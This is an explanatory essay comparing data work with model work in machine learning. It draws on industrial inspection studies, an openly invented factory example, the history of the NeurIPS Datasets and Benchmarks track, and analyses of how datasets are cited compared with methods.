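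Nieberl, Zeiser and colleagues (2025), at BMW and a German university, compared tuning a model with improving its data in *Enhancing the Performance of Computer Vision Systems in Industry*. They trained a small network to tell good parts from defective ones in two public sets of photographs, one of metal castings and one of leather. Tuning the network's settings gave a score of 83% on the castings. Removing 39 wrongly labeled images raised the score to 86%, adding flipped and resized copies raised it to 89%, and adding 59 artificial pictures of defects raised it to 93%. Missed defects fell from 20 to 7.

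The leather results are much weaker than they look. Tuning gave 53% accuracy only because the network classified every piece as good, and 32 of the 60 test pieces were good. Adding flipped copies then lowered accuracy to 27%. Artificial pictures raised it to 62%, or 37 of the 60 pieces, five more than classifying every piece as good.

The work on the model in this comparison was also weak. The network had just two convolutional layers, and Nieberl and colleagues adjusted its settings but didn't try a different design. They mention another team that reached 99.72% on the casting data by adapting large networks already trained on other pictures. The two scores may come from different test images, but the gap suggests that a better model would have raised the score more than all the data repairs together. Those large networks were trained on a much bigger dataset, so switching to one can also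 be a way of bringing in more data.

Cleaning labels doesn't always improve a model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. Neither removing suspect apps from the training data nor flipping their labels raised the model's AUC above the baseline of 0.79. Flipping changed the labels of fewer than 1% of apps, too few to move the overall score. One cleaning method flagged about a third of the dataset, but many of those apps were difficult cases that the model needed to learn the boundary between the classes. The test labels also contained errors, so a better model could still be marked wrong for correct predictions.

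Instead of correcting bad labels, an engineer can use a training method that tolerates mistakes. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) compares a new correction tool with several such methods. On a set of clothing pictures, one tolerant method scored 92.84 out of 100 and the corrected labels gave 88.76, although the tolerant method also used a different network. Correction consistently did better when a language model had supplied the labels and many were wrong. Together with the steel plant case, these results suggest that repairing labels helps most when the dataset is small or the labels are very noisy. An engineer usually doesn't know how noisy the labels are until two people have labeled the same sample.

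### Data cascades

A model that scores well on clean data can still have problems that appear only in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) use the term "data cascade" for the growing damage that an early data problem causes later in a project. They interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and lending. Of these, 92% reported at least one cascade and 45.3% reported two or more.

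| Cause | Share reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions differ from the training data | 54.7% | Bad weather shifts a roadside camera, and the software stops detecting traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A team predicts poaching sites from records that leave out most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
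| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Colleagues change the format of the records, and a medical robotics team loses four months of data |

Changes in working conditions took longest to emerge, up to two or three years, and almost always showed up after the system was in use. One group's models for detecting eye disease were trained on spotless images and failed when small specks of dust appeared. For this reason, a few interviewees had added noisy pictures to their training data, whereas Ng advises throwing them out. Both can be right, because a model learns nothing from a picture too blurred for an inspector to judge, but slightly dusty pictures that an inspector can still read prepare it for real use.

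Some of the remedies were inexpensive. A team collecting data in a Nordic ocean kept such detailed field notes that a record of when they stopped for lunch later explained a fault in the data and saved much of the dataset.

Sambasivan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and asked them about data quality, but didn't ask the same questions about model failures. The 92% figure therefore shows that data problems are common in this kind of work, but not that they do more harm than bad models. The regional differences are based on small groups. Conflicting incentives affected 8 of the 14 interviewees in Africa (57.1%) and 2 of the 16 in the United States (12.5%).

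### One month at an invented factory

MIT CSAIL's course page *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* recommends exploring the data and fixing basic problems, training a simple model, using that model to improve the data, and only then trying other models. A model has to come before most of the data work because its mistakes show which data to fix. The course also advises repeating the last two steps. This leaves open when to switch from improving the data to improving the model, which a few small trials can settle.

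Suppose a factory makes metal brackets. All the numbers in this example are invented. The factory has 4,000 labeled photographs for training and 1,000 for testing, and an engineer has 20 working days to improve a network that sorts good brackets from defective ones.

The engineer starts with the labels. Two inspectors separately judge the same 400 photographs and disagree on 60, of which 48 show scratches. They agree that any scratch over 3 mm makes a bracket defective, and relabel the test photographs by that rule. The network gets 120 of the 1,000 test photographs wrong under the new labels, an error rate of 12%, but the company needs 6%.

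Scratches account for 72 of the mistakes, dents for 30 and oil stains for 18. The network is worst at stains, misclassifying 18 of the 30 stained brackets, but fixing all of those mistakes would cut the error by only 1.8 points. Fixing the scratch mistakes would cut it by up to 7.2 points.

To plot a learning curve, the engineer trains the network on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 photographs and gets errors of 18.0%, 15.7%, 13.7% and 12.0%. Each doubling cuts the error by about an eighth, so 4,000 more photographs should bring it to about 10.5%. Getting to 6% this way would take more than 130,000 photographs.

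To test relabeling, an inspector applies the 3 mm rule to 1,000 of the training photographs, which takes two days. A network trained on those 1,000 has an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 15.7% with the old labels, a cut of about a quarter. If relabeling all 4,000 gave the same cut, the error rate would fall from 12% to about 9%.

To test a model swap, the engineer trains a larger network on the 4,000 photographs with their old labels. It gets 114 of the test photographs wrong instead of 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

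| Option | Expected error | Further days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 4,000 more photographs | 10.5% | 20 |
| Relabel the other 3,000 | 9.0% | 6 |
| Use the larger network | 11.4% | 0 |

Relabeling should come first, since it gains the most and takes less than a third of the month. The engineer should then rerun the trials, because contradictory labels may have limited the larger network, just as the new method in the spam-filter example did little until the new data arrived. Training the larger network on two or three amounts of data is also worthwhile, since learning curves can cross, as Banko and Brill's did.

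In a second invented factory, which looks for cracks in X-ray images of castings, the same trials suggest that the model is the main problem. Two inspectors disagree on only 8 of 400 images. The error is 14.3% with 2,000 training images and 14.0% with 4,000, so more images would hardly help, and relabeling 1,000 of them barely changes the error. The network also gets 13% of its own training images wrong, which suggests that it can't distinguish some cracks from sound metal. The engineer finds that it shrinks each image to 128 by 128 pixels, which erases the finest cracks. A network that reads the images at full size gets 5% wrong with the same images and labels. The engineer should spend the month making that network fast enough for the production line.

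### Rival orderings

Both factories had chosen their problem before the month began. Several proposals for organising the work also start with choosing the problem, before anyone collects data, cleans it or picks a model.

CRISP-DM, a standard procedure for data-mining projects that a group of companies drew up in the late 1990s, begins with the business problem, then moves to understanding the data, preparing them, modelling, evaluation and deployment. This order is meant to avoid wasted work. MIT Sloan Management Review blames many failed data science projects on teams that start analysing before they agree on the problem. It adds that quickly cleaning up bad data may be the wrong job, because it is often more useful to find out why the data are bad and fix the cause. At the bracket factory, that would mean teaching every inspector the 3 mm rule, which would help even if the company gave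 up on the software.

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, NASA researcher Kiri Wagstaff extends the process past evaluation to include interpreting the results, telling people in the relevant field, and persuading them to use the method. Of 148 papers with experiments at a leading machine-learning conference in 2011, only one interpreted its results in terms of the field its data came from. Wagstaff's best argument is that a score is meaningless without knowing what it is for. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99%. On this view, the bracket factory's 6% is the most important number in the project, and somebody should be able to explain where it came from.

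*Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* proposes starting from a real task, choosing measures of success that suit it, drawing on knowledge of the subject, and fitting the method to all three. This can change which method works best. In many problems with satellite images, a simple random forest beats the Vision Transformers that do well on standard benchmarks. It can also change how models are tested. Splitting records at random can greatly overstate how well a model will do in a region it has never seen, so researchers should hold out whole regions (a factory could hold out a whole production line). Work that starts from one application can still be useful in others. Fourier neural operators, a method for solving the equations of fluid flow, now also help to predict the properties of materials. Alán Aspuru-Guzik co-wrote both this proposal and the ranking that puts data first.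 The two are compatible if researchers use the application to choose the problem and then apply the ranking.

Guoping Qiu's *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* proposes six stages before a researcher chooses a dataset and a model: formulating the problem, studying how the camera forms the image, working out what information is lost, stating assumptions, identifying what remains ambiguous, and planning the evaluation. Part of the reason is that if two different scenes produce exactly the same picture, no network can tell from the picture which scene the camera saw, however much data it learned from. It can only guess the more likely one. The second factory's X-ray images did contain the cracks. If the scanner had blurred them away, the full-size network would have failed too, and the factory should have spent the money on a better scanner. Qiu doesn't blame researchers for starting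 with a model, since ready-made code is easy to get, scores are easy to compare, and publication cycles are short.

Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez's *Position*, from a 2026 machine-learning conference, starts with an idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does. The idea should predict a pattern, which Diaz-Rodriguez calls a signature, and researchers should then design an experiment to detect it. The best argument for this order is that a higher score doesn't show what caused it, particularly when several things changed at once, whereas a specific prediction can fail. A small group may also have enough resources to test one. At the bracket factory, the idea is that inconsistent scratch labels cause most of the errors. If so, the network's mistakes on scratches should cluster around 3 mm, and relabeling should help with scratches much more than with dents. If dents improved just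 as much, the engineer's explanation would be wrong even though the network had improved.

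## The NeurIPS datasets track: how dataset work is credited

Few people will spend a year building a dataset if they get little credit for it. If new datasets advance machine learning more than new methods do, their creators should get at least as much recognition through conferences and citations. Until 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, published very few dataset papers. That year it opened a separate track for them, with its own reviewers and rules.

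### Why the conference opened a separate track

Two of the track's founders, Vanschoren and Yeung, write in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that fewer than five accepted papers a year focused on proposing a new dataset before the track existed. Vanschoren puts the count at 4 out of 1,903 in the 2025 slides *Benchmarking (in) AI research*.

Vanschoren and Yeung partly blamed incentives. A good score on a few popular datasets helped a paper get accepted, while tests on less familiar real-world data were harder to publish. They also blamed review rules written for algorithms. NeurIPS reviewed papers double-blind, with authors' and reviewers' names hidden from each other, but a dataset often sits on a website that identifies its makers. Reviewers also had no instructions to check how people had collected the data or whether the data would stay available. The new track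 let reviewers see the authors' names and required authors to document their data and keep them accessible. It credited dataset work with a NeurIPS paper, which researchers already wanted.

The track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. About 55% of these introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks, and 25% both. The first papers were published in separate proceedings, but the track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*. Submissions rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In 2024 the track accepted about 460 papers, or 25.3% of submissions, compared with 25.8% for the main conference.

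Many people were willing to do dataset work once they could publish it. The matching acceptance rates are weaker evidence of how much the field values datasets, because the organisers were deliberately aligning the track with the main one.

Reviewers still find datasets hard to judge. A dataset paper is rarely wrong the way a proof or an algorithm can be, so scores tend to be high and close together. Whether a dataset for a small field is worth as much as one for a popular problem is also a matter of opinion. In 2025 the organisers therefore asked senior reviewers to rank the papers as well as score them. Of 851 authors who answered a NeurIPS survey that year, a quarter thought the reviews needed to improve. Their complaints included too much emphasis on new methods and too little on real-world impact. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 11% had not looked at the datasets directly.

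The organisers also pointed out that a new algorithm can show a better score on the day its authors submit it, while a dataset's impact depends on what other people do with it afterwards.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

Most datasets get little use after publication. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. They found 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers, and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or translation.

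Koch and colleagues measured concentration within a task using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose papers have used a task's four datasets 64, 20, 8 and 8 times. The average difference between two datasets is 30 uses, and the average dataset has 25 uses. Dividing 30 by twice 25 gives 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the rise was weaker in language processing.

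According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM, eight datasets each appeared in the catalogue more than 500 times across all tasks, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks. In the median computer vision task, about 72% of the papers that Koch's team counted did so, compared with 27% in language processing.

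A few institutions supply most of the popular datasets. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its last author, and found that twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. This count omits CIFAR-10, which helped the AlexNet team develop its design, because the dissertation that introduced it was missing from the study's publication database. If the count had included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes instead of ten, seven institutions would have accounted for more than half of the uses.

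These figures support the claim about impact for a handful of datasets, since thousands of papers depend on them, but they don't justify advising an ordinary researcher to make a dataset in the hope of similar influence. Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a shared test works only if many people use it, and that large collections are expensive to make. But they suspect that researchers choose famous datasets to make their results look legitimate, even when a less familiar one would suit the problem better. They welcome the NeurIPS track but doubt that rewards alone will spread influence more widely, and they recommend funding people at poorer institutions to make datasets.

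### AlexNet has three times ImageNet's citations

Even the most successful datasets get less credit than the methods tested on them. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao describes asking a Stanford class for the most impactful AI papers. The students named only methods and models, such as the Transformer, AlexNet and GPT-3. Yao calls ImageNet arguably the most impactful benchmark, yet it has less than a third of AlexNet's citations. The Transformer first achieved strong results on WMT'14, a set of translation tasks from a 2014 workshop. The workshop's report has about 1,300 citations, while the Transformer paper has more than 160,000.

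Yao offers two explanations. Inventing a method took more insight than turning something people already do, such as translating, into a test, and a good method can be used for more tasks. The Transformer went on to work for images, language and reinforcement learning, while WMT'14 remained a translation test. That is a difference in impact, and people who think datasets matter more need an answer to it. They could reply that web text has been used as widely as the Transformer, since developers have built chatbots, coding tools and much else with it. But the web has millions of authors and no single paper to cite.

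### What citation counts miss

Some researchers use a dataset without citing it. Heller and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, found that 47 of 218 medical imaging conference papers using public data (21.6%) referred to a dataset without citing it, for example by giving a web address. Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues (2024), in *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences*, searched 4,835 papers for 20 public medical datasets. For nearly every dataset, around 10% of its appearances were mentions without a citation.

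The same search turned up the opposite error. More than 25% of the appearances were citations with no sign that the researchers had used the data, often in a general remark in the introduction. The true share is probably lower, because Sourget and colleagues could not get the full text of 132 of the 233 papers in this group.

Missing citations are too few to explain Yao's figures. If a fifth of WMT'14's users had failed to cite the report, adding the missing citations would raise the count from about 1,300 to about 1,600, still a hundredth of the Transformer's.

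The comparison also depends on which paper stands in for the dataset. The WMT'14 report describes a workshop's contests, while much of the training text came from older collections, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. ImageNet's credit is split between the 2009 paper that introduced it and a later one about the contest. MNIST has the reverse problem, because people cite it through a paper about a neural-network method. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) traces some of this confusion to datasets that lack their own permanent identifier, so people refer to them by name, description or an associated paper. Adding up ImageNet's papers would narrow its threefold gap with AlexNet, perhaps by a lot, but no such correction would close a gap of 120 to 1.

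The biggest weakness is that Yao compares the most famous methods ever published with whichever benchmark each was tested on. Citations are extremely unequal among papers of every kind. In *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, a personal project covering three leading conferences from 2013 to 2025, only 14.6% of papers had 100 or more citations. Some of the rest are too recent to have many, but the WMT'14 report, with 1,300, still has far more than most papers about methods. Dataset use is also very unequal. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets were used in as many papers as all the others in their fields combined. Whether datasets or methods seem to matter more therefore depends heavily on which examples one picks.

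### The missing comparison

A fair test would compare all the dataset papers and all the method papers from the same years, looking at their typical citations as well as their most famous successes. Nobody seems to have published such a test for machine learning. Souza and colleagues' citation analysis of CIFAR-10 isn't one, because it compares papers that used different datasets.

The nearest equivalent comes from software engineering, where a conference on mining software repositories has had a track for data papers since 2013. In *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021) found that these papers received fewer citations than the conference's other papers. They then read the citing papers and found that only 440 of 1,169 citations came from work that used the data. About 65% of the datasets had been useful to at least one other study, but many of those 440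 citations came from the teams that had made the data.

This is evidence against the claim that the average dataset has more impact than the average method, at least in software engineering. How far this evidence carries over is uncertain, partly because software engineering datasets rarely become shared tests with leaderboards, as ImageNet did. Li, Huang and Jeng (2025) write in *Are data papers cited as research data?* that it is largely unexplored whether citations to data papers reflect reuse.

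*A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (Pramanick and colleagues, 2023) compares the influence of tasks, methods, datasets and metrics directly. It applied a causal discovery algorithm, which infers causes from patterns in past records, to a large archive of papers on language processing. Pramanick and colleagues concluded that tasks and methods were the main drivers of research, followed by datasets, while metrics had minimal impact. If tasks count as problem framing and metrics as evaluation, this order agrees with Cheng and colleagues' ranking only in putting evaluation last. But Pramanick and colleagues measured what moves researchers from one topic to another, not what makes systems work better. They also inferred causes without running an experiment.

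NeurIPS has published dataset and method papers together since 2022, and by 2024 it was accepting them at almost the same rate, so researchers could now make a much better comparison of the two.

Even that would measure only the credit papers receive, and the incentives that shape research also affect citations. Koch and Peterson argue that when researchers can get prestigious publications only by beating the best score, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, discusses their argument. If they are right, some method papers are cited because the system produces so many similar papers that need to be compared with one another. A low citation count for datasets could then mean either that datasets matter less or that the field undervalues them, and we couldn't tell which from the count alone.

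### From methods to problems and evaluation

Yao does not expect methods to keep their lead. He argues that AI now has a general recipe, which combines training on huge amounts of text, more computing power, and reinforcement learning for models that reason. In his illustrative numbers, a new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks don't help much either, because the recipe solves each new one sooner. Yao concludes that choosing what AI should do, and measuring whether it does it, now matters more than inventing ways to train it.

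Yao's reasoning supports the importance of data more than the citation figures do. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment the system acts in, and the priors, meaning what the system already knows. For decades researchers cared about them in that order. OpenAI then put environments first. It built Gym, a standard collection of games, followed by projects meant to turn the internet and the computer into games. Its systems learned some individual games, but what they learned in one setting did not transfer to another. In Yao's account, they lacked the general knowledge a model gets from training on text. Yao suspects that the old order of priorities should have been completely reversed. Text supplied much of the missing knowledge, but extracting it also took the Transformer and a great deal of compute.

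The essay's main complaint about evaluation is that by 2025 AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on exams, with little visible effect on the economy. Yao thinks tests differ from real work in basic ways. Most tests give a program a task and leave it alone until it finishes, while someone who contacts customer service expects to go back and forth. One newer benchmark, tau-bench, adds a simulated customer. Most tests also treat every task as independent. An engineer who has fixed ten bugs in a company's code will probably fix the eleventh faster, but a test that starts afresh each time doesn't measure that improvement. Yao wants researchers to question assumptions like these and build tests that today's recipe can't already pass.

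Yao's claim puts framing and evaluation first, but data still matters, because somebody has to write the tasks for a new test. Companies also buy thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, which shows that the recipe needs a steady supply of material made by people. The claim is better read as advice about what is scarce now than as a permanent ranking.

NeurIPS moved in the same direction a year later, renaming the track Evaluations & Datasets for 2026. It explained that as models become more alike and more widely available, the choice of evaluation more often determines what researchers conclude. The organisers count user studies, simulators and audits as evaluation, as well as benchmarks. A submission can be a critique of an existing test, and it doesn't have to beat an existing score.

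The track still accepts datasets, including those meant only for training, but authors must now state which claims their data can support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. If the data are for training, authors must also explain how to evaluate models built with them. A submission that releases a large collection without saying what problem it addresses, how it shapes evaluation, or what claims it is meant to enable doesn't give reviewers enough information to assess it. The NeurIPS call for papers also makes double-blind review the default again, except for datasets that can't be made anonymous.

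The rule fits Cheng and colleagues' version of the impact claim, in which the influential paper provides both a dataset and its first machine-learning application.

The drawback of the 2026 rule is that some data become valuable for reasons nobody foresaw. The Protein Data Bank opened decades before anyone could have described how to test a neural network trained on it. An archive like that would probably have trouble meeting the rule, and its makers might do better with a journal such as *Scientific Data*, which publishes descriptions of datasets for their own sake.
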